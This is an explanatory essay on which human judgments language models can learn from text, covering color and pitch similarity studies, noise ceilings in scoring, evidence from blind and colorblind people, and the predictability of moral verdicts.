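# Which Human Evaluative Judgments Can Be Learned from Text Alone

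## What it means to learn a human judgment from text

Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing, and this training also enables them to predict many human judgments. Researchers can test this by asking a model and a group of people the same questions, such as how similar two colors look, how wrong it is to yell at a waiter, or how much a burn hurts, and comparing the answers. The answers match closely for some judgments and poorly for others, and it is not obvious in advance which judgments will match.

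Language models have reproduced human judgments of color better than judgments of food. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky et al., 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the similarity of pairs of colors written as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, and its ratings reproduced the familiar color wheel. In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee et al., 2025), six models were given the ingredient lists and nutrition facts of two plant-based products and asked which one a panel of tasters had found more satisfying. The best model was correct on 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for chance and 73% for a crude rule that favored the product with more fat and salt. The test included only the easier pairs, those on which the tasters' ratings differed by a statistically significant margin.

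These two results cannot establish that text conveys how things look but not how they taste, though that may be true. The tests differ in more than the sense involved, because one was about what colors are like and the other was about which food is better.

### Perceptual and evaluative judgments

A perceptual judgment is about how something appears to the senses, without assessing its worth. Examples are that a shade of orange looks closer to red than to green, or that a note sounds like the one an octave above it. An evaluative judgment is about how good, bad, pleasant, painful, tiring, dangerous or acceptable something is. Similarity ratings for color and pitch are perceptual. Two people can agree about every similarity among fifty colors and still want opposite colors on their bedroom walls, so a model that recovers the color wheel perfectly may not have learned anything about which colors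 people like. At most, the wheel can help a model extend a known preference to similar colors. Someone who dislikes one shade of mustard probably dislikes the neighboring shade too, but the model has to learn about the first dislike from another source.

Perceptual judgments about food are easily confused with liking. In *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026), tasters rate how closely a plant-based product resembles the animal product it imitates. The benchmark sensibly separates this judgment from liking, since a burger can be a faithful copy of a bad beef burger. Perceptual judgments are also not necessarily easy to learn from text. In the 2025 food study, the best model scored 75% on which product tasted saltier but only 64% on sweetness, the same as its score for satisfaction, even though the nutrition label lists both sodium and sugar.

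The distinction matters for the systems that developers use to steer AI. A preference model predicts which of two options a person will prefer. A reward model, usually fitted to such preferences, scores outputs, and developers use those scores to train another model. Both involve evaluative judgments, often from people who have only read about the options, so a model's ability to reproduce the color wheel is little evidence that either is reliable.

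### Five targets at different distances from text

Even among evaluative judgments, "what people think" can mean several things, and some of them lie much closer to the written page than others.

Ratings of words are the human judgments closest to text, because the thing being judged is itself text. Psychologists ask people how strongly they connect a word such as *adventure* with taste, movement or emotion, usually on a short numerical scale. A model can rate the same word on the same scale, and it is given everything the person was shown.

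When judging the similarity of named stimuli, a person looks at patches of color or listens to tones, while the model receives names or numbers that stand for them. To match the person's judgments, the model has to relate these labels to one another as people relate the colors or tones themselves. Text contains plenty of material for this, because writers often describe one color as a shade of another.

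The average verdict on a described situation is further from text. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person, and found a correlation of 0.95. These verdicts are in one respect nearer to text than color is, since people and the model read the same words. They are still further out because the description does not contain the verdict. Readers supply it from what they know and care about, and for bodily situations they may also have to draw on a remembered sensation.

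An average also hides differences between people. One patient may rate her pain 7 while the patient in the next bed answers 3, and the written record may contain nothing that distinguishes them. This matters more when people differ widely, as they did in TasteBench, where agreement between tasters was 0.077 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model could predict that panel's average very well and still be of little use to an individual diner.

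Choices made during an experience, such as a runner slowing down or a cook letting go of a hot pan, are the furthest from text. The person may never put the judgment into words, and the bodily state behind it changes from minute to minute.

Studies do not always fit neatly into this order. The food panels produced an average judgment from people who had eaten the product, while the models had only the label. This kind of mismatch between the information people had and the information the model had is worth looking for in every such experiment.

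There is good evidence that results for one target can fail to carry over to another, even when the words stay the same and only the task changes. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on two kinds of task that psychologists had already given to people. In the first, the models rated nouns on 14 dimensions such as color, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.76, against a highest attainable value of about 0.87. In the second, the models listed the properties that came to mind for an abstract word, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, inner states and mere word association. No model scored above 0.38 on this task, although two groups of people would agree with each other at above 0.9. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models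 reached 78.4% of the attainable score when rating and 31.8% when listing. Their lists relied on word associations and included too little about emotion and inner states. Since success on one question about a word may not carry over to another question about the same word, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to judgments about something as different as a sore knee.

The distant targets are also harder to test. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that any test of a text-only model has to give it a description in words and get an answer in words. An experience that resisted description could not be included in such a test. Once somebody had described it, a model could in principle learn the description without having anything resembling the experience. The published evidence therefore probably overrepresents judgments that people find easy to put into writing,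 and a run of good scores should be interpreted with that in mind.

### How researchers score a prediction

Most studies report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Others report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people do. Both are reasonable measures of whether a model reproduces the pattern of human ratings, but they don't show whether its ratings are too high or too low overall.

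Suppose people rate three injuries 2, 4 and 6 for pain, and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7. Each model rating is half the human rating plus four, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Pairwise accuracy is also perfect. But the model's ratings are too high by 3, 2 and 1 points. These errors don't matter if the only question is which injury hurts most. They do matter if a clinic treats everyone rated 5 or above, because it would treat all three patients instead of the one whom people rated that high. A researcher who needs the ratings to match people's in size, and not only in order, needs a measure of the errors, such as the average squared difference between the model's ratings and people's.

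Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good or neutral acts as better. They also used fewer distinct scores. Across all 60 situations, one model used 9 and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The gaps in ratings are more serious than this difference in variety, which is probably partly an effect of averaging, since a mean over many people can fall almost anywhere on a scale while a single answer tends to be a round number.

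There is a second complication, which is that human ratings are noisy. If a new group of people rated the same items, their averages would come out somewhat different, and no model can predict the part that changes by chance. The best score a predictor can expect, given this variation, is the noise ceiling. To calculate it for a correlation, treat each observed average as a stable signal plus random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the signal:

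$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{signal})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{observed averages})},\qquad r_{\max}=\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

The second formula follows because the best possible model would reproduce the signal exactly, and the correlation between the signal and the observed averages is the square root of the reliability. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) gives the full derivation. If ratings have a reliability of 0.64, the highest expected correlation is 0.80.

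Researchers can't observe the signal directly, so they estimate reliability by dividing the raters at random into two groups, averaging each group's ratings of each item, and correlating the two sets of averages. Averages from half the raters are noisier than averages from the full panel, so researchers adjust the correlation *r* upward with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). They repeat the procedure over many random splits. If the two halves correlate at 0.47, the estimated reliability of the full panel is 0.64, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.80.

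A model that correlates with those same ratings at 0.60 has reached three quarters of the maximum possible correlation, which is 0.80. It would appear to beat people if the comparison were with 0.47, and to be nearly perfect if it were with 0.64. Both of those numbers are too low to serve as the maximum because each half of the panel has its own noise, whereas a perfect model would have none. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* points out that split-half reliability gives the largest share of variance a model can explain, not the largest correlation, and its survey of published work suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one.

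The 2023 preprint of *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues), the study behind the color wheel, reported a split-half correlation of 0.46 for judgments of how similar spoken consonants sound, which GPT-4 appeared to beat with 0.57. The published version gives 0.63, which matches the Spearman-Brown correction of 0.46, and describes GPT-4 as on par with people. But the ceiling for GPT-4's score is the square root of 0.63, or 0.79, well above 0.57. For pitch, the same correction changes little, with GPT-4 at 0.92 and the ceiling at about 0.97.

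"On par with people" could still be fair if it means only that the model matches the group about as well as one person does. That standard can be far below the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) calculates both for ratings of second-language speaking fluency. With 80 raters, the averages were so stable that a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99, but a single trained rater correlated with the group at only 0.62. A model at 0.75 would beat the typical rater and still miss much of what the group agreed on.

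Models can be noisy too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies judgments of whether images look authentic, lowers the ceiling further to account for disagreement among ten separately trained copies of the same model. With language models, researchers usually reduce noise by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers.

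This arithmetic assumes that raters differ only by random error around a shared value. That is a fair approximation for the loudness of a tone, but often not for liking. If half a panel loves cilantro and the other half finds it soapy, the average rating of a dish made with it falls near the middle of the scale. The formula treats the split as noise, even though each person may be consistent. A model can therefore reach the ceiling for predicting the average without capturing that people are divided about the dish.

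### Why "text-only" is hard to establish

Strictly speaking, a text-only model is one trained on writing and no images, sound or sensor readings. Many of the models in this literature do not qualify. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, so its success with hex codes shows that the question can be posed in text but does not show that the knowledge came from text. TasteBench went further and included photographs of the products in the prompt. Researchers can use older models trained without images, but those are weaker in general, so a poor score may reflect the model more than the limits of writing. They can partly check this by seeing where an image-trained model improves, since pictures should help much more with color than with pitch.

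Developers also adjust most chat models after training them on text, often using human ratings of the models' answers. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without this later stage were moderately closer to people when listing properties, though they could not fully separate its effect from that of the prompts. Developers had not disclosed the training recipe for most of the models in the study. When an adjusted model predicts what people like, it may have learned to do so partly from people's direct ratings of its answers.

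The test itself may also have been in the training text. Of the six human datasets that Marjieh and colleagues used, four came from earlier publications, and only those for pitch and consonants were new. The 464 moral scenarios had also appeared in earlier psychological studies. A model that has memorized a table of ratings has, in a trivial sense, learned them from text, but it has learned only the outcome of one survey. It may be unable to extend that outcome to a color or a misdeed that the survey left out, and testing it on the original items would not distinguish it from a model that can.

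Researchers can guard against memorization by collecting new ratings, altering the items slightly so that a memorized answer no longer fits, or removing brand names and other clues that would let a model recognize an item. New ratings are the most convincing of these defenses, but once published, they can end up in the training text of the next model.

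## How text carries the structure of color and pitch

People use the names of similar colors in similar contexts, so their writing contains evidence that orange looks more like red than like blue, even though few people write this down. *Orange* and *red* both appear near *sunset*, *flame* and *autumn*, while *blue* appears more often near *sky* and *denim*. A model that learns to predict the next word has to learn these patterns, and so it learns something about which colors look alike.

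### From word patterns to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how patterns of this kind can produce a definite shape inside a model. Their main example is the calendar. Writers use *ski* mostly when they are writing about winter and *beach* mostly when they are writing about summer. Suppose that each seasonal word *i* has a time of year $t_i$ at which people use it most, and that its use falls off on either side:

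$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

Here *g* is a bump that is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If two words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

where *K* depends only on the shape of the bump. Two words appear together more or less often than chance would predict, and the size of the effect depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January is therefore related to March as June is to August.

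A simple word-embedding model turns each word's pattern of co-occurrence into a list of coordinates. Karkada and colleagues proved that, under this symmetry, the leading coordinates of each word are the cosine and sine of its position in the cycle, which puts the words on a circle. Further coordinates oscillate faster and with smaller amplitude. Words on a continuum with two ends, such as the years of a century, form an open curve instead. They found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. When they deleted every entry in the co-occurrence table pairing one month with another, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like *ski* still separated winter from summer.

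They mention the color wheel as another cyclical continuum but did not test the statistics of color words, so the explanation for color is partly an analogy, though a plausible one. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that an OpenAI text-embedding model's coordinates for English color names form a loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. They had first removed dull and very bright colors, names taken from fruits and gemstones, and some outliers, so the loop describes vivid colors with ordinary names.

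People also describe this structure explicitly. Music textbooks explain that doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave and that notes an octave apart share a letter name, and painting manuals give the order of the hues. A model can learn these facts as it learns any others. It probably relies on such explanations more for pitch than for color, because people rarely describe a sound by its frequency outside technical writing.

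Numeric codes can contain part of the answer as well. In a hex code, the first two characters give the amount of red, the next two the amount of green and the last two the amount of blue, so a model can compare two colors by comparing numbers. A frequency *f* in hertz converts to a position on the piano keyboard, counted in semitones, by

$$p = 12\log_2(f/440) + 69$$

On a scale numbered in semitones, a tone of 440 hertz is at position 69 and a tone of 880 hertz is at position 81, twelve semitones higher. This distance can be calculated from the two frequencies, but no similar calculation is possible with words such as *quinine* or *oboe*. An experiment that uses numerical codes for one sense and words for another may therefore make the first sense seem easier to learn from text than it is.

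### Similarity ratings across six modalities

Marjieh and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covered pitch, loudness, color, spoken consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note). For each pair of stimuli, they wrote a prompt with a one-sentence description of the human experiment and a request for a similarity rating, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt then listed three example pairs with the ratings people had given them, and the target pair with its rating left blank. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rated every pair ten times, and the researchers averaged the ten ratings.

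| Modality | Stimuli | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 14 colors | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

These are the published figures. The preprint by Marjieh and colleagues gave 0.89 for color and the same values for everything else.

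The three modalities at the top of the table are also the three with numerical labels, so their lead over taste and timbre, which are near the bottom, may not mean that language describes them better. This is clearest for loudness. The eight tones span only 3.5 decibels, and subtracting one decibel figure from the other would probably do well too. Eight tones also make only 28 pairs, so the three examples in the prompt included the answers to about a tenth of the test.

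The taste score is hard to interpret for other reasons. The human data show how often people mistook one flavor for another, among substances that included salt, a salt substitute, sugar, an artificial sweetener and the bitter compound quinine. The researchers counted two flavors as similar if people often confused them. They had reliability figures only for pitch and consonants, the two datasets they collected themselves. Without a noise ceiling for taste, it is unclear whether 0.54 is a poor score or a fairly good one.

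The researchers checked whether GPT-4 was just doing arithmetic on hex codes. When they replaced each code with the nearest standard color name, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.79, even though two of the 14 colors ended up with the same name, *red*. When they replaced the codes with words that 17 people had associated with the colors, it fell to 0.53. The codes help a little, but color names alone are enough to produce most of the correlation, and even loosely associated words produce a good part of it.

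They also gave GPT-4 pictures of the colors, and it scored 0.77. That comparison is less fair, because the picture version had no example ratings and only one answer per pair. GPT-4's gain over the average of the other two models was no larger for color (0.15) than for pitch or taste (0.16 each), which is better evidence that image training was not the main cause of the color result.

For pitch, GPT-4 might have looked up each frequency in a memorized table of notes. To test this, the researchers shifted every frequency by a tenth of a semitone so that none matched a standard note. GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.95.

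Tones generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear two notes an octave (twelve semitones) apart as unusually similar. The models' average ratings showed both patterns. Multidimensional scaling, a method that turns similarity ratings into a map with similar items close together, arranged GPT-3's pitch ratings in a spiral with one turn per octave, which is how psychologists have long drawn pitch. GPT-4's ratings of 23 colors produced the color wheel. The researchers had interpolated some of these colors to fill gaps between the original 14.

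The models' pitch profiles were somewhat exaggerated compared with people's, as one might expect if the models relied on music theory. GPT-4's explanations also fit this account, since they mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. However, a model's explanation does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

### Color names in English and Russian

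Color naming shows more directly how much the language of the text matters. Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the models to name 330 standard color samples from a list of 15 names. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 distinguished the two when prompted in Russian, but drew the boundary in a different place than Russian speakers did. *Siniy* was its main name for 18 samples, compared with 29 for Russian speakers, and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 26.

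Overall, GPT-4's color names matched those of English speakers only moderately. It scored 0.59 on a measure where 1 means that two groups divide the samples identically and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. People in an earlier laboratory study scored about 0.75 against the same speakers. GPT-4 greatly overused *turquoise*, which was its main name for 46 samples and people's for 15. Its naming also got worse when the researchers gave the colors in other numerical systems instead of hex codes, but its similarity ratings stayed about as accurate. The researchers suggest that the model learned to name colors largely from web pages, where hex codes are common.

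The model put the same color code in different categories in the two languages. The naming data don't show whether the language of the prompt changes how the model represents the color itself, or whether the model has one representation and two sets of names for it.

### Models trained without images

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, so the cleanest evidence about text alone comes from text-only models. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied three early ones, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' internal representations of 18 common color words with those colors' positions in CIELAB, a color space designed so that distances match how different two colors look.

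The similarities among the words were loosely related to the similarities among the colors. For BERT, the rank correlation reached 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences from the web, compared with 0.17 for the best of the raw co-occurrence counts. In a second test, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted a color's position from the representation of its names. They scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the colors. BERT scored up to 0.76 and the raw counts 0.70 to 0.72. Simple counts of which words occur together therefore already contained most of what this test could recover, as one would expect from the mathematics of Karkada's team. Warm colors matched better than cool ones. Words that often occur in fixed combinations matched worse, presumably because a phrase like *red tape* has little to do with what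 red looks like.

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal representations of newer models and reached rather different conclusions. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with the human similarity data that Marjieh's team had compiled. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers mapped the stimuli separately at each one. Colors formed a ring and pitches an arc, most clearly in the intermediate layers, and both shapes faded toward the output. The taste map had roughly the right overall arrangement, but it matched people's judgments of individual pairs less well and varied more from layer to layer.

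Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found a much weaker match. They gave six models, five of them text-only, color descriptions that people had written in several languages, and compared the models' representations with CIELAB on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first layers, and declined in later layers. Descriptions that contained a basic color word, such as *bright red*, matched three to four times as well as those that did not, such as *dull teal*. The researchers conclude that the models learn how languages organize color words rather than how colors look.

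Their results seem to show that the structure is coarse and depends heavily on a few common words, but they are weaker evidence that perceptual information is missing. A simple classifier using an early layer of Mistral-7B could tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The decline in later layers is also compatible with good similarity ratings, because those layers prepare the next word, and nobody had asked the models to compare two colors. Likewise, someone who knows how similar teal and navy are can read the word *teal* without thinking about it.

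### Evidence from people who lack the sense

People born blind provide a separate check on what language can convey about color, since they can learn almost nothing about hue from touch or hearing. Unlike a text-only model, though, they have other senses and can ask questions. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts reports that many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that colors form a circle. According to Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, work by several groups, including Saysani and colleagues (2018), suggests that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of color similarity.

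Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is less complete. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 congenitally blind adults and two groups of sighted adults on animals' size, height, shape, texture and color. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* recounts that blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Perhaps this is because people often mention that elephants are big but have little reason to compare a bear with a cow. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued in a reply to Kim's team that the way sighted people talk does little to help blind people learn the typical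 colors of animals. Language may thus convey the similarity between colors better than it conveys the colors of animals. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* describes a similar pattern in more recent data, in which blind and sighted people share much knowledge but differ in the fine detail, most of all for animals.

Blind people can also work out appearances that nobody has described to them. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind participants explained their answers by what the maker would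 have wanted, for instance that a fairy tale book would use colors to catch a child's attention.

A version of GPT-4 that accepted only text correlated at about 0.5 with both groups. The differences within pairs are more revealing, because they remove whatever comes from the general type of object. On these, GPT-4 correlated at 0.60 with blind participants and at only 0.23 with sighted ones, which was not statistically significant. With 30 pairs, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that language leads people and models to similar guesses, and that sight adds corrections. (GPT-4 explained its estimate for the manual by referring to "most I've seen", which is another reason not to take such explanations literally.)

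Even quantitative facts about the senses can be learned from text. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* compared how blind and sighted adults, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the likelihood that someone would see or hear a thing in a described situation, such as glancing at an object from across the street. Blind and sighted people gave very consistent answers, and the models' judgments correlated highly with theirs, but both models underestimated how well people can perceive.

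Colorblind people are an intermediate case. Red-green colorblindness affects around 8% of men of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, and people who have it grow up with the same color language as everyone else. A 2025 study by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, which they summarize in the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, asked color-seeing adults, colorblind adults, painters and ChatGPT to assign colors to abstract words and interpret metaphors. Some metaphors were familiar, such as "on red alert", and others were new, such as "a very pink party".

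Colorblind and color-seeing adults gave very similar color associations, so ordinary color vision does not seem necessary for them. Experience still made a difference, because painters gave the interpretations richest in perceptual detail. ChatGPT's associations were consistent from one attempt to the next, but it often had trouble explaining them, interpreting new metaphors or reversing its own associations. New metaphors are a better test than conventional ones, because a conventional metaphor can be learned as a second meaning of a word, much as one learns that *blue* can mean *sad*. Such learning may explain why a first experiment in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, which used fairly conventional metaphors, found no difference between blind and sighted people.

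Brain studies suggest why sight could add to color knowledge without being essential to it. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites a review of work that found one form of color knowledge, derived from language, in both blind and sighted people, and another, derived from the senses, only in sighted people.

### What similarity leaves open

Suppose a model has learned the similarity of every pair of colors perfectly. Those similarities alone may still not determine which color is which. Take four colors spaced equally around a wheel, and count the distance between them in steps:

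| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Yellow** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Green** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Reflecting the wheel across the line from red to green swaps yellow and blue but leaves every number in the table the same. Yellow is still one step from red, one from green and two from blue. Rotating the wheel by one step, so that red moves to yellow's place, yellow to green's and so on, doesn't change the table either. In all, eight assignments of the four names fit the table equally well. Similarity ratings also cannot show which end of the pitch scale is high, because turning the scale upside down preserves every distance between notes.

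One reply is that real color judgments are less symmetrical than this. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested the point with 93 colors in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023). They had GPT-4 rate the dissimilarity of every pair of hex codes, removed the labels, and used an algorithm to match the model's colors to those of 426 people with typical color vision. The algorithm looks for the matching that minimizes

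$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is how different people find colors *i* and *j*, $D'_{kl}$ is how different the model finds colors *k* and *l*, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight with which the algorithm matches *i* to *k*. The sum is small when two colors that are far apart for people end up matched to two colors that are equally far apart for the model. If the real color space could be rotated or reflected as freely as the four-color wheel, the algorithm would have no reason to prefer the correct matching.

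GPT-4 matched 91.4% of the colors correctly, where chance is about 1%. GPT-3.5 matched only 11.8%, so not every language model does this well. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its success may not come from text alone. CIELAB reached only 4.3%, even though its distances correlated with people's judgments at 0.71, not far below GPT-4's 0.77. CIELAB is therefore an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, which is another reason to be cautious about the low scores that Loyola and colleagues obtained with it. However, a low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one, since people with typical vision and people with red-green colorblindness matched each other at only 7.5%.

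A second reply is that text contains much more than similarities. People write that lemons are yellow and that a piccolo plays high notes, and a few fixed points like these can determine the rest. In the four-color table, knowing which points are red and yellow leaves only one possible assignment. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) suggests that a language model can make some use of such fixed points. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes it, the researchers gave a GPT model 60 color codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from a different part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% for chance. The score is modest, but the marking was strict: *wine* counted as wrong if the expected answer was *dark red*. The researchers also used rotated versions of the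 color space, in case the model had memorized which name goes with which code, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains.

Even complete anchoring does not resolve an old philosophical puzzle, the inverted spectrum. Two people might agree on the name of every color and the similarity of every pair, while one experiences red as the other experiences green. They would answer every question the same way, so no written test could detect the difference, and it would not affect predictions of their judgments.

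The gap between similarity and value matters more in practice, since a model that can identify which point is yellow may still be unable to predict whether people like yellow. The most obvious way to learn this is from emotional associations. *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?* reports that people associate similar emotions with a patch of color and with the color's name, so words convey much of this meaning. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly people associate 71 colors with various concepts correlated strongly with human ratings, though this model was also trained on images. The associations people learn from language may also be weaker than those they learn through sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*,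 found that people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

Associations differ from preferences, since someone can associate red with anger and still buy a red car. To predict what people like, a model needs text in which they say what they like, or at least text from which it can infer this.

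## Why moral and emotional judgments are well recorded in text

Moral judgments are common in text. In novels, advice columns, court rulings and arguments with strangers, people describe acts as cruel, unfair or generous, and they often explain why. A model that learns to predict this writing has to learn which judgments people make about which acts.

### Verdicts and reasons in writing

The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole records moral judgments unusually directly. Users describe something they did in a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 22,451 dilemmas posted there in the second half of 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies, or about 30 per dilemma.

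A reply such as "you were wrong, because she had told you about the allergy" contains the whole judgment and the fact that decided it. A model can therefore learn to predict a harsher verdict when someone ignores a warning, even in situations nobody has posted about. Replies that disagree are also useful because they show which excuses people accept.

Text conveys sensations less fully than moral judgments. When someone writes that the coffee burned her tongue, readers have to draw on memories of their own burns to judge how bad it was. Readers told that an act was cruel already have the verdict, even if they also feel something. This is a difference of degree, because people also write "the worst pain of my life", and moral words convey the strength of a verdict only roughly. People can also correct each other's use of moral words in public, whereas nobody is in a good position to tell a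 stranger that her headache is milder than she thinks. If someone calls a late reply to an email *evil*, others will object that it was only rude, and their objections become part of the written record.

Short descriptions of an act also tend to include the facts on which the verdict depends. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, suggest that moral judgments may be especially easy to predict because they depend heavily on whether the act was intentional, whether it caused damage and whether the victim was vulnerable. A model can often find all of this in one sentence. Real situations are less clear-cut than those in most tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that these evaluations focus mainly on whether models match people on carefully curated scenarios.

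### The dispute over the 0.95 correlation

Dillion's team took the 464 scenarios behind the 0.95 correlation from five published papers. The scenarios included stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The researchers used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and included 16 other scenarios with their human ratings as examples in the prompt. In the one dataset that allowed a breakdown, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for both genders and all age groups. The researchers had expected the model to do badly, and they describe the result as a single anecdote that does not support strong claims.

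According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, they also checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorized the scenarios by giving it the opening of one and comparing its continuation with the original text. The two differed, which they took as evidence against memorization. This check can detect word-for-word memorization, but a model may have learned what people think of stealing a parking space without being able to recite any sentence about it.

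A more serious problem is that when items fall into two distant groups, predictions can correlate very highly with human ratings just by separating the groups. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder's team repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios and four models, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The published human averages were between 2.4 and 3.4 for the 16 good acts and between −3.5 and −2.0 for the 14 bad acts, on a scale from −4 to 4. A rule that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate with these averages at 0.99.

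The agreement is much weaker within each group. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correlate with people's at about 0.56 among the bad acts and roughly zero among the good ones. These figures are imprecise because the human averages within a group lie close together, but they suggest that the model's agreement with people comes mostly from separating good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 scenarios probably contains more mild and neutral acts, which would make the score of 0.95 there more impressive, but some of that agreement must still come from separating good from bad.

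According to Ohio State University, text-davinci-003 was one of the two models Matthew Grizzard's team tested, so the large errors the team found despite a high correlation also apply to the model that produced the 0.95 figure. A 2021 paper by Grizzard was one of the five sources of scenarios for that original result. The two findings are compatible because a model can rank a varied list of acts roughly as people do and still exaggerate the extremes.

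### New and reworded situations

If models learn moral judgments from reasons as well as verdicts, they should be able to judge acts that nobody has written about. To test this, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, assembled 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans, and trained a language model, Delphi, on them. Delphi's verdicts matched people's on 92.8% of situations kept out of its training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

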